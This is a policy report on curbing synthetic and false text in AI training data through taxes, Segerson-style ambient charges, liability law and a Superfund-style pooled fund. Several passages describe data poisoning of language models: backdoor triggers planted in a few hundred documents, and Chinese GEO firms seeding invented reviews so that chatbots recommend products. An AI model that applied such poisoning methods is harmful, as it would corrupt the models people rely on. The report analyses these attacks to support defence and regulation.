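| Deezer | Labels and no recommendations | Small, because the tracks are not openly available |

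Amazon's cap could move material into the data commons, because someone who reaches the limit can put the next book on a free website. Google's policy has the widest reach because it reduces the reward for publishing spam on any site that depends on search traffic. It doesn't deter people who write for crawlers and don't need visitors, who may include the operators of the Pravda network.

Podcasts are more exposed than music because most are free to download and no single company controls publication. *Taxing the Slop* cites a count by the Podcast Index, a public directory, in which fewer than half of the new shows from one 24-hour period were identifiably made by people.

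### A tax on every token

Mike Pepi, a technology writer, proposed a "slop tax" in The Guardian, a tiny levy on the largest AI companies to support cultural institutions, artists and researchers. Critics object that nobody can agree on which content counts as slop. *Taxing the Slop* suggests avoiding this dispute by charging producers for the volume of content they generate, regardless of quality.

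Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss AI taxes more generally. They count misinformation among the externalities that might justify a tax, because false content is cheap to produce and the work of checking it falls on users, platforms and public institutions. They also warn that these harms are hard to trace to particular outputs, and that taxing a proxy instead can misprice them.

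The number of tokens is a poor basis for a cap or charge. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged developers $10 per million output tokens. A 1,000-word article is about 1,330 tokens, so generating one at that price costs about 1.3 cents. Prices vary widely between models, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact price.

The table shows how much different tax rates would add to the cost of three kinds of use. The chatbot user gets ten answers a day of about 500 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens a month. The programmer runs a coding agent that produces 50 million tokens a month.

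| Tax per million tokens | One 1,000-word article | Chatbot user, per month | Programmer, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.13 cents | $0.15 | $50 |
| $10 | 1.3 cents | $1.50 | $500 |
| $75 | 10 cents | $11.25 | $3,750 |
| $750 | $1 | $112.50 | $37,500 |

Suppose a spam page earns its owner $1 from adverts before it disappears from search results. A tax of $10 per million tokens would double the cost of generating the page, but the owner would still keep more than 97 cents. To remove nearly all the profit, the tax would have to be about $750 per million tokens, or 75 times the pre-tax price. The chatbot user would then pay over $1,300 a year in tax, although none of their conversations reached the web.

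The recipe and lifestyle sites that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account had more than 290,000 posts. If each post were 1,000 words long, a model could have written them all for under $4,000 at the GPT-5 price. Doubling that bill would hardly matter to a business of this size.

A token tax would also fall on text that readers never see. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers usually bill for it as output. A carefully reasoned article could therefore be taxed several times as much as a careless one of the same length.

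Faivre and Cen describe three ways in which companies respond to a tax. They may do less of the taxed activity, replace it with something else, or raise their prices. Each response is a problem for a token tax:

- Companies may reduce output mainly by shortening reasoning or private answers, which does nothing for the web.
- A spammer may switch to an open-weight model on a rented computer. The same articles would then appear without the tax, and probably without a watermark.
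- A provider that sells monthly subscriptions may raise the price for everyone, so the heaviest publishers would pay little more than anyone else.

Taxing machine-written pages only when they are published would leave private use alone, but a regulator would have to identify those pages. At the prices He and Govindan quote, a commercial detector costs nearly 7 cents per page, about five times as much as generating a 1,000-word article. The open detector is far cheaper, but its false alarms would lead the regulator to tax many people who wrote their own pages.

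Nobody has a sound basis for setting the rate either. A corrective tax should equal the damage from one more unit of synthetic text, which is unknown. Cai's model supports either a tax or a subsidy, depending on how providers compete. A small levy could still raise money, as Pepi intends, but it would not noticeably reduce the amount of synthetic text.

### Charging everyone for the total

Economists have a method for cases in which a regulator can measure the pollution in a river but not what each farm adds. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging each suspected polluter according to the total, and published a journal version in 1988. Karp, another economist, calls the payment an "ambient tax". For polluter $i$ it is

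$$T_i(x) = \begin{cases} t_i\,(x-\bar{x}) + k_i & \text{if } x > \bar{x} \\ t_i\,(x-\bar{x}) & \text{if } x \le \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the measured pollution and $\bar{x}$ is the target. The rate $t_i$ applies to every unit above the target, and $k_i$ is an optional fixed penalty for missing it. When pollution is below the target, the payment is negative, so the polluter receives money.

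Suppose four AI providers generate most of the synthetic text on the web, and each percentage point of unlabelled synthetic text above a target does $10 million of damage. A regulator sets $t_i$ at $10 million for every provider, with no fixed penalty. If the web is two points over the target, each provider pays $20 million, so the four together pay $80 million for $20 million of damage.

Charging four times the damage gives each provider the right incentive, even though it looks unfair. For example, one provider might be able to reduce the total by a point by spending $6 million on better marking and on checks of customers who generate text in bulk. Society would gain $10 million, so the work is worth doing. If the four providers split a bill equal to the damage, this provider would save only $2.5 million and would not do the work. Under Segerson's charge it would save the full $10 million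 and would do it. If the work cost $12 million, the provider would rightly refuse.

At one point below the target, the regulator would owe each provider $10 million, paying $40 million in total for an improvement worth $10 million. Segerson suggests two ways to limit these payments. The regulator can use only the fixed penalty, or combine a low rate with a smaller penalty. With only a fixed penalty of $30 million, a provider would spend up to $3 million to reduce the chance of missing the target from 50% to 40%.

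Another risk is that the providers cooperate. Together they save $40 million for each point they remove, so they might spend $35 million on a reduction worth $10 million. They could achieve that reduction by refusing useful work, such as translations for small websites.

Segerson's scheme is attractive for the web because a regulator would not need to trace any page to its source or tell companies how to reduce total pollution. It would need only a reliable measurement of that total, which would be hard to get.

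The estimate of 23.6% by Visokay and colleagues has an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. At $10 million a point and a target of 21.6%, each provider would owe $20 million at the central estimate, but measurement error alone could put the bill anywhere from $13 million to $28 million. The team's small pilot, where the false-alarm rate drifted, gave results as low as 9%, at which the regulator would owe each provider $126 million. These figures also cover all synthetic text. To count only unlabelled text, the regulator would have to subtract text that carried a readable mark, which would add more error.

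Random error matters less than it appears from these figures. Segerson assumes that polluters care only about their average payment, and errors that cancel out over the years leave that average unchanged. Even a detector that always read two points too high would not change how much a provider saved by removing one more point. It would add $20 million to every bill, which would be unfair and would very likely lead to lawsuits.

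Providers can also influence the measurement, which is a bigger problem. An AI company can train a model to write in ways that detectors miss, whereas a farmer cannot hide phosphorus from a laboratory test. The method developed by He and Govindan already missed all the sites they made with two recent models, though there was no sign that the models' developers had intended this. An ambient charge would reward a company for making the problem worse, because synthetic text that looks human lowers the measured total and is also harder to filter out of a training corpus.

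The total also depends on things that providers do not control. A crawl still contains pages from earlier years, so a provider could improve sharply and still pay for old text. Measuring only new pages would solve this only if their publication dates were reliable. If several newspapers closed, the synthetic share and every provider's bill would rise, even if no more synthetic text were published.

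### What happened in the Everglades

Florida has one of the few long-running tests of collective responsibility for farm runoff. Phosphorus from sugar farms south of Lake Okeechobee was flowing into the Everglades, a marsh whose native plants need very little of it, and cattails were spreading. The federal government sued the state in the late 1980s. The state's Everglades Forever Act of 1994 confirmed that the farming area as a whole had to release 25% less phosphorus than in a baseline period, which Florida Politics gives as 1979 to 1988.

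The programme combines this target with required practices. The South Florida Water Management District's *Everglades Program* (2018) requires landowners to hold a permit and follow an approved plan, which they build from options such as applying fertilizer more precisely, controlling soil erosion, and holding rainwater longer before pumping it out. They must also monitor the phosphorus they release. As long as the whole area meets the target, the district takes no action against a farm for releasing too much phosphorus, though it can still act if the farm neglects its plan or monitoring.

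If the area misses the target, the protection ends and the district sets maximum loads per acre for particular drainage structures. Their operators have 45 days to submit a better plan and about two years to meet the limit. Under an option offered at the start, a farm that began monitoring early and then cut its own phosphorus by 25% would be exempt from these limits, even if its neighbours failed. This partly answers Segerson's objection that ambient penalties cannot reward a polluter who does more than its share.

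The farms have never come close to triggering the limits. They released 68% less phosphorus in the first compliance year (WLRN, 2016). The South Florida Water Management District (2026) reports a 62% reduction for the year to April 2025 and an average of 57% over 30 years. The reduction was 65% the following year, according to Florida Farm Bureau's *Everglades Farmers Nearly Triple Phosphorus Reduction Goal* (2026). The district would find the area out of compliance only if the area missed the target three years in a row.

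These results are much better than voluntary programmes have usually achieved, but the target may have been too easy. Melodie Naja, chief scientist at the Everglades Foundation, told WLRN that new farming practices normally take several years to affect water quality, so a 68% reduction in the first year was surprisingly large. Naja also criticised the use of an average, which can hide large differences between farms.

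Yoder, Roy Chowdhury and Hauck (2020), in *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades*, looked for those differences in 22 years of records from 166 small drainage basins. In the wet season, phosphorus per acre fell in 80 basins, rose in 23 and showed no significant trend in 63. Most of the changes were small. The records begin at about the time the programme did, so some of the basins without a trend may have made one large improvement early on and kept it up. But once the area as a whole was far below its limit, no farm had much reason to cut phosphorus further, and Yoder and colleagues conclude that incentives for continued improvement would be valuable.

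Meeting the farm target has not been enough for the marsh. The state also built about 60,000 acres of artificial wetlands to filter the water after it leaves the farms. Since May 2026, a stricter standard has limited phosphorus in the water leaving these wetlands to 13 parts per billion in three years out of five, and to 19 in any year. None of the wetlands fully met that standard in the five years to April 2025, according to a report by the advocacy group Friends of the Everglades, described in Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*. Newer figures from the district showed that four of the five partly complied.

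Farmers pay a tax towards the wetlands, but the rate does not depend on the phosphorus readings, so the programme is not an ambient charge. According to the Florida Senate, the tax is a flat $25 an acre until November 2026 and lower after that. The threat of individual limits seems to hold the farmers to the collective target. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) develops a similar idea in theory, using the threat of stricter measures to get polluters to act. Such a threat has a practical advantage over Segerson's charge, because a small measurement error can change someone's bill only if the total is close to the limit.

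The Everglades farms are also far easier to monitor than most diffuse sources. The land is so flat that farms have to pump their water into state canals, and monitoring stations at the pumps record flow and phosphorus every day. Several dozen farms may share one pump, but the district knows which ones they are, so it can carry out its threat. The web has no equivalent of these pumps. A provider's logs come closest, but they record everything its models wrote without showing which small part people went on to publish.

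### A few providers or millions of publishers?

An ambient charge cannot work for web publishers. Under Segerson's formula, every plumber with a chatbot-written page would be billed $20 million. If a regulator instead divided the charge by the number of publishers, each plumber would save only a tiny fraction of a cent by publishing nothing.

Caps on publishers are hardly better. A limit of 1,000 new pages a day would catch some spam networks, but their owners could spread the pages over more domains, and a legal cap would also restrict legitimate speech. Required practices are more realistic if they apply to the services that small publishers share. For example, website builders could add a machine-readable declaration to pages that their own AI tools write, so site owners would not have to do anything.

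Large AI providers are few, easy to identify and rich enough to pay, so they resemble the Everglades farmers more closely. But they control only part of the total. Much of the rest may come from open-weight models, whose users would pay nothing, and each provider would be charged for text it could not have prevented. A small provider would also face the same $20 million bill as the largest one. Segerson's formula allows different rates for different polluters, but to set them the regulator would need to know how much each one's efforts affect the total, and it can't observe that.

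An auditor can measure the part of the problem that providers control separately for each company. The test described in the previous section shows how many of each chatbot's articles still carry a readable mark after extraction. A company that does badly can then pay a penalty without its competitors being charged. A collective charge for the text that nobody can trace would give providers a large bill and few useful ways to reduce it.

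## Who could be held liable for polluting training data?

Businesses that publish false claims to sell something are the easiest to hold liable, because consumer law already forbids this whether or not a model is trained on the claims. A lawsuit over damage to a model would usually fail, since hardly anyone could connect a particular page to a particular wrong answer. In the European Union, a new product liability law will soon let some injured people claim compensation from the companies that make AI systems, even if somebody else wrote the false text.

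### What a claimant has to prove

Most lawsuits over carelessness are claims for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it, and caused damage of a kind that courts compensate. The details differ between countries, and the examples here mostly follow US law.

Suppose a clinic publishes a chatbot-written page that recommends ten times the safe dose of a children's medicine. American judges often test for breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which skipping a precaution is careless if

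$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the chance of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the harm. If a nurse could check the page for $20, and an unchecked page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 injury, skipping the check saves $20 but creates an expected loss of $100, so the clinic is in breach.

A parent who followed the page would have a reasonable claim, because clinics owe a duty to their patients. Ordinary publishers owe their readers much less. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A US appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check whether the book was accurate.

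Now suppose a developer trains a model on the clinic's page, and a year later the chatbot gives another parent the same wrong dose. If 400 web pages contain the mistake, the chatbot would very likely have given the same answer without the clinic's page. Neither that page nor any of the others was therefore a necessary cause of the injury. Courts sometimes relax the requirement that a cause be necessary when several causes would each have been enough alone, but one page in 400 would rarely be enough. The most direct way to prove the page's effect would be to retrain the model without it, which no injured parent could afford. The parent would also have to show that the chatbot didn't find the dose in a live search.

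A developer that sued the clinic would be claiming for the cost of extra filtering or for a poorer product. American and English courts generally do not award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

People who plant false claims on purpose cannot plead an honest mistake, and they may leave better evidence. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in 250 planted documents and nowhere else, those documents are the obvious cause of the backdoor. But often nobody is entitled to sue. A person can sue over a lie that damages their reputation, and a company can sue over lies about its products or a competitor's false advertising, but a false story about an election may not injure anyone in particular.

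The hardest case is a site owner who asks crawlers to stay away and serves false pages to those that come anyway. The owner never promised the crawlers accurate text, and a developer that ignored the request could hardly argue that it reasonably relied on the pages. But an intruder's misconduct does not excuse every trap. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's supreme court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun that wounded a thief.

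A maze of nonsense is fairly harmless, but a page of plausible, invented drug doses is closer to the shotgun, because a stranger could eventually follow the advice. The risk also grows if the owner shows the false pages to every crawler, including those that obey robots.txt or collect pages for public archives. No court seems to have ruled on such tools. The owner's best defence would be causation, since so few of these pages have turned up in training corpora.

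### When do lawsuits deter harm?

The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm even if few cases reach court, but only if it makes carelessness more expensive than care. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether they are likely to escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

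The second and third can be put into a simple formula. If $q$ is the chance of a successful lawsuit, $D$ is the damage and $A$ is everything the defendant owns, then

$$\text{expected payment} = q \times \min(D, A)$$

Suppose a spam operator could prevent $100,000 of damage by spending $5,000 on checks. If a successful lawsuit were certain and the operator could pay the damages, it would save money by running the checks. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is 2%, the expected payment is only $2,000, so the operator skips them. If the operator also owns only $20,000, the expected payment falls to $400. A court could in theory make up for the low chance of a successful lawsuit by multiplying the damages by 50, to $5 million, but the operator could still pay only $20,000.

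| Shavell's factor | Small website or spam network | Large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The owner knows whether anyone checked a page | The developer knows its training data far better than a regulator does |
| Ability to pay | Often poor | Usually good |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Very high | Lower, because users know whose chatbot they asked |
| Running costs | High compared with the harm from one page | Lower for a serious injury |

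Lawsuits are therefore much better suited to developers than to small publishers. Regulation can also fail, because officials who know little about a risk may set the wrong rules. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

### How courts handle untraceable harm

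Courts have met untraceable harm before, mainly in cases about chemicals and medicines, and have sometimes relaxed the ordinary rule on causation.

**Public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as the use of a river or road. A government can sue to stop the interference or make the defendant pay for cleanup, without tracing each victim's injury. Courts have split over such claims against makers of lead paint. Rhode Island's supreme court rejected one in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint. A California appeals court upheld another in 2017 because three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

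The California reasoning could in principle apply to a company that promoted a text generator for filling the web with invented reviews. A government would first have to persuade a court that the public has a legal right to an accurate data commons. Courts have long recognised public rights to clean air and open waterways, but none seems to have recognised a similar right in web text. A nuisance order against lawful but false writing would also face the speech protections described below.

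**Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines killed the fish in a landowner's lake. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the landowner to sue both companies together, although nobody could tell how much of the harm each had caused.

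This rule can work for two pipelines, but not for 400 websites. The injured parent would sue whichever publisher had the most money, perhaps a newspaper that had repeated the wrong dose once. The newspaper would have to pay the other 399 sites' shares of the damages, with almost no chance of recovering the money from them. The rule is more reasonable for a few parties who worked together, such as a client, the marketing firm it hired to plant false reviews, and the owner of the websites that published them.

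**Market-share liability** comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The drug could cause cancer in daughters ten or more years after their birth, and by then nobody could tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made a particular mother's pills.

The court first considered an older case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction and one had hit a man in the eye. Each hunter had to prove that he hadn't caused the injury or pay damages. The Supreme Court of California would not apply that rule directly to DES, because Sindell's appeal involved only five companies and the responsible one might not be among them. It also refused to hold the whole industry responsible for following a common safety standard. A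 federal court had earlier applied that idea to six makers of blasting caps, but warned that it might be unreasonable for an industry of countless small producers.

Instead, the court divided the damages by market share. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a "substantial" share of the DES, each would pay a part of the damages equal to its own share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it only began making DES after Sindell was born. The same court later confirmed that defendants with 90% of the market would together pay 90% of the damages.

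Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. Courts in several other states have refused to adopt the rule.

The majority's answer depends on all the pills having the same formula, and web pages aren't uniform in that way. Suppose four providers' chatbots wrote 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the synthetic text in a corpus. Under the majority's rule, the first provider would pay 40% of the damages for the children's overdose, even if its chatbot had always refused to give doses and had written mostly accurate translations.

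A deeper difference from the DES cases is that a model blends many pages, so there may be no single page responsible for a given harm. Each DES daughter was injured by one company's pills, and the missing fact was which company's. A developer can often list the pages it trained on, which the DES manufacturers could not do for their patients, but nobody can reliably say how much each page affected the model.

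Market shares make more sense for identical copies of one false claim. If three companies placed the same invented medical study on 600, 300 and 100 pages, a court could reasonably divide the damages 60, 30 and 10 percent. But the court would have to count the copies left after deduplication, because a filter that removed every repeated page might keep only one, which could belong to any of the three companies.

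### Free-speech limits

Many false statements are legal, and a law against polluting training data could not simply ban them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the federal law that made such claims a crime. Four of the six held, in the main opinion, that falsity alone does not remove a statement's constitutional protection.

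The justices distinguished lies that cause a specific kind of harm, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, from other lies. US courts would therefore probably uphold a law against invented ratings in advertisements but strike down a general law against publishing false pages that a model might collect. The case for a general law is especially weak because its supporters could not show how much harm a typical page causes.

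Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects people who host other people's words. If someone plants a false comment on a blog about apple trees, the blog's owner is generally not liable for it, but the commenter can be. This rules out most US claims against the operators of comment sections, forums and website platforms, who could block planted text most easily. Section 230 does not protect anyone who helped to create the content. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the section probably does not protect its provider from claims over them, but the question is not settled.

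European law allows more restrictions, but it does not ban falsehood in general either. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but permits limits necessary for purposes such as public safety. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated freedom of expression by convicting a lawyer who, during an election, had passed around a forged newspaper report of the president's death. But in 2022, the EU's General Court upheld a ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT, citing RT's support for the invasion of Ukraine.

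The EU's Digital Services Act deals mainly with hosts and platforms. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, and governments cannot order it to monitor everything. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health, which can include false but legal posts. Most synthetic text is on small independent sites, which have no such duty.

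### What existing law already covers

Consumer law applies most clearly, because a regulator can punish a misleading sales claim without proving that a model learned it. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or never used the product. Each knowing violation can cost more than $50,000. The travel site with hundreds of chatbot-written hotel reviews would be an obvious target. EU law also bans fake reviews.

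It is harder to hold the company that supplies the writing tool liable. A tool that can write a false review can usually write an honest one too, so a regulator needs evidence about how customers use it. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could turn a few words into a detailed product review, and Rytr agreed to stop offering that feature. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025.

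In most countries, computer-misuse laws make it an offence to hack into a hospital's website and change its medical advice, or to break into a company's training database and alter its files. These laws are a poor fit for false text that people publish on their own sites. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send information in order to damage a computer without permission, and "damage" includes harming the integrity of data. A prosecutor might try to apply this to a tool that feeds false pages to crawlers, but the crawler requests the page, and its operator decides whether to add the text to a training corpus.

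Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to make data less reliable. A site owner is clearly authorised to change their own pages, so the risk of liability would be greater for someone who uploaded poisoned files to another organisation's dataset in breach of its access rules.

Governments can sanction foreign campaigns that ignore courts. The EU sanctioned Russia's Social Design Agency in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024. Sanctions freeze any assets within reach and forbid local companies to supply money or, in many cases, services, so a European hosting firm that knowingly rented servers to the agency would break the law. Sanctions do not remove text already spread to other people's websites. The agency's later plans for imitation encyclopedias suggest that sanctions did not stop it, though they may have made its work more expensive.

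### China's action against seeded chatbot answers

China has gone further than most countries in treating polluted AI data as a law enforcement matter. In August 2025, its Ministry of State Security warned that false text in training data threatened national security, and that errors could compound as later models trained on AI output. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, also quotes Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, who wanted the law to make malicious poisoning a crime and assign liability for careless contamination.

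Public attention then moved to generative engine optimisation (GEO), in which companies pay to have chatbots mention their products. Much of it is legal. GEO firms usually study which sources a chatbot draws on most and publish suitable material there. On 15 March 2026, a television exposé showed firms using the same methods to plant invented reviews and experts, and chatbots recommending a smart wristband that did not exist.

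北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported in June that the trade had survived the exposé and become better known because of it. Firms now described their service as improving a brand's "cognitive accuracy" in chatbots rather than influencing the chatbots' answers. They tested their work by asking a chatbot the same questions before and after publishing the material. An engineer at a state research institute told the newspaper that investigators should first establish whether a false answer came from training or from pages the chatbot looked up while answering.

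In April a ministry notice, reproduced in 环球网's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, described a supply chain that ran from writing software to fake accounts and manipulated rankings. Parts of the chain crossed borders. A security specialist quoted in 郭's *国际合作必不可少,普通用户也有贡献,治理AI“投毒”需结合多方力量* says that no single country's law covers the whole operation, because the planner may be in one country, the servers in a second and the chatbot's users in a third.

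China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign on 30 April against AI-generated disinformation and what it called "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the campaign also covered data poisoning.

The known fines were small and concerned ordinary false advertising. In Beijing, the market regulator fined Baifu Technology, a GEO firm, 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). The firm had claimed an overall score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. According to *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026), investigators found that Baifu had adapted the figures from competitors' advertising and placed them on several media sites to improve its position in AI search. It had also bought itself six award plaques for 2,400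 yuan.

Shenzhen's regulator fined another firm the same amount, as IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reported in October. The firm had built a system to test which sources chatbots tended to use, then posted made-up industry ratings on several social platforms. The regulator relied on a general ban on false commercial claims and on rules against unfair competition online.

Neither case required proof that the false claims had changed a model. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, the competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain that a regulator who alleges false advertising need not show that a chatbot repeated the claim or that a customer believed it. It is much harder to prove that a firm disrupted the chatbot itself, since a chatbot that quotes a false page may be working normally. One chatbot answer proves little, so 陈 and 朱 suggest repeated tests over time, records of unusual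 citations and logs of what the firm published.

陈 and 朱 would place the main responsibility on a client who orders false claims, and would also hold a GEO firm liable if it invents data or knowingly helps. They think an AI provider should be liable for failures in the parts of its system it controls, but not for every false page its chatbot quotes. They also identify a gap in liability. A firm can repeat carefully selected facts on many sites until a chatbot gives a one-sided answer, even though no single page is clearly false.

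It is too early to say whether the fines deter anyone. The newspaper investigation appeared before most of the reported enforcement, so it is not evidence that the fines failed. But $7,000 is a modest cost for a business with paying clients, especially if few firms are caught. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes the voluntary standards the industry now has on measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation.

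### Should developers pay instead?

European law increasingly places duties on developers, who are easier to find than polluters. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Their training data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

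Neither article applies to an ordinary chatbot just because it trains on the web. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but that does not require them to check whether each page is true. The act relies on regulators and fines, and does not itself give an injured person a right to compensation.

The revised Product Liability Directive does create such a right. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. It can also presume a defect after a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent the injury, and Article 10 could be such a rule.

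Under the directive, a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. Suppose a medical AI system recommends the overdose because its developer trained it on the clinic's page and 399 others. The child's family would need to show only that the system was defective and that its advice caused the injury. They would not have to identify any of the 400 publishers.

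The law therefore treats the false page and the AI system very differently. In a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, a health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, and the revised directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information, which the directive doesn't cover, or evidence of defective software.

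The directive provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for forming a wrong opinion about a brand or a politician. It also excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity. A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In countries without such a law, a claimant would have to prove that the developer was careless, which public guidance makes somewhat easier. *AI Data Security* (2025), from US and allied cybersecurity agencies, gives advice on protecting training data, and a court could use that advice as a benchmark. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. A developer that ignores such warnings will find it hard to argue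 that an attack was unforeseeable.

The economic argument for making developers pay comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. A developer can filter a corpus once, whereas a regulator would have to find thousands of authors. The California court argued similarly in *Sindell* that a drug manufacturer is best placed to discover defects and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

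Whether developers can prevent errors most cheaply depends on how many developers there are. Suppose 1,000 publishers could each prevent their errors by spending $500 on checks, for a total of $500,000. If an equally effective filter cost each developer $50,000, five developers would spend $250,000, and filtering would be cheaper. Twenty developers would spend $1 million, and checking the pages before publication would be cheaper.

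The assumption that a filter works equally well is also doubtful, because fluent falsehoods often get through. Strict liability could push developers to discard anything unusual, including accurate pages in less common languages. It would also be hardest on small companies that cannot afford good filters or insurance.

Another objection is that if developers always pay, the polluter goes unpunished. A marketing firm that plants false reviews would keep its fee and have no reason to stop. A developer that compensates a victim may be able to recover the money from the firm under national law, which would shift the cost to the firm that chose to pollute. That works only when the developer can identify the firm, prove its pages contributed to the harm and find assets to collect, so it would help most against large commercial campaigns and hardly at all against scattered pages published carelessly.

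## Could a pooled fund clean up or preserve the data commons?

A pooled fund collects money from an entire industry, so nobody has to prove which company caused which harm. The best-known example is the US Superfund, which pays to clean up contaminated land. A similar fund for training data could pay for work that no single developer has enough reason to do, such as marking suspect pages in public crawls or commissioning articles on neglected subjects. It could not clean the whole web, because new synthetic and false pages would keep appearing.

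### How Superfund works

Congress created Superfund in 1980 to deal with old factories, mines and landfills, some of which had polluted the ground before any environmental law applied. EPA assesses each reported site and puts the worst on a National Priorities List. It then looks for the companies responsible. Those that can pay must clean up the site themselves or repay EPA for doing it. If they have gone bankrupt or disappeared, a trust fund can pay. In *Superfund*, testimony to the US Senate, Gómez (2025) counted 1,340 active sites on the list.

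Taxes on industry supplied 68% of Superfund's revenue from 1980 to 1995, according to Proskauer's *A newish chemical excise tax effective July 2022*. Oil refineries and importers eventually paid 9.7 cents a barrel, and manufacturers paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). A 1986 law added a small tax on the income of larger corporations in every industry.

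Taxing 42 raw materials was efficient because manufacturers make many other chemicals from them. But a careful refinery pays the same rate as a careless one, and a company may have to pay both the tax and the full cost of cleaning up its own site. Supporters reply that the tax collects money from companies that might later go bankrupt.

### What happened when the taxes lapsed

The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and the fund had spent the last of the tax money by the end of fiscal year 2003. After that, it depended mainly on general tax revenue. GAO's *Superfund* (2015) found that annual funding from Congress fell from about $2 billion to $1.1 billion between 1999 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Spending on long-term cleanup at sites outside federal land fell from about $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion.

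EPA also removed fewer finished sites from the list. Its officials blamed smaller budgets but said the remaining sites were also more complex, so the lapse in taxes was probably not the only cause.

Congress restored the chemical tax in July 2022 at double the old rates, and the petroleum tax in January 2023. EPA can now spend the revenue without waiting for an annual vote. The taxes raised about $1.2 billion in 2024, less than half the original forecast, and $1.6 billion in 2025, which was 26% below forecast, according to Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites*.

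Congress has meanwhile cut its own contribution from roughly $1.2 billion a year, before the taxes returned, to $283 million for 2026. With the $1.6 billion in 2025 tax receipts added, the programme has about $1.9 billion, excluding a one-off grant of $3.5 billion. Its funding has therefore risen by only about $0.7 billion, because the rest of the tax money replaced general funding. This moves the cost from taxpayers to industry, but it pays for much less extra cleanup than the full $1.6 billion would.

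A fund for data would face the same risks. It would need an income that lasts as long as the problem, and a rule to stop governments from cutting other support as the levy comes in. Polluters who can pay should also remain liable, or the fund will cover costs they could have paid themselves.

A fund also needs a way to tell when a cleanup is finished, which can be difficult even for soil. In 1994, EPA removed the Ringwood Mines in New Jersey, where a Ford factory had left paint sludge, from its cleanup list. It put the site back in 2006 after more pollution was found.

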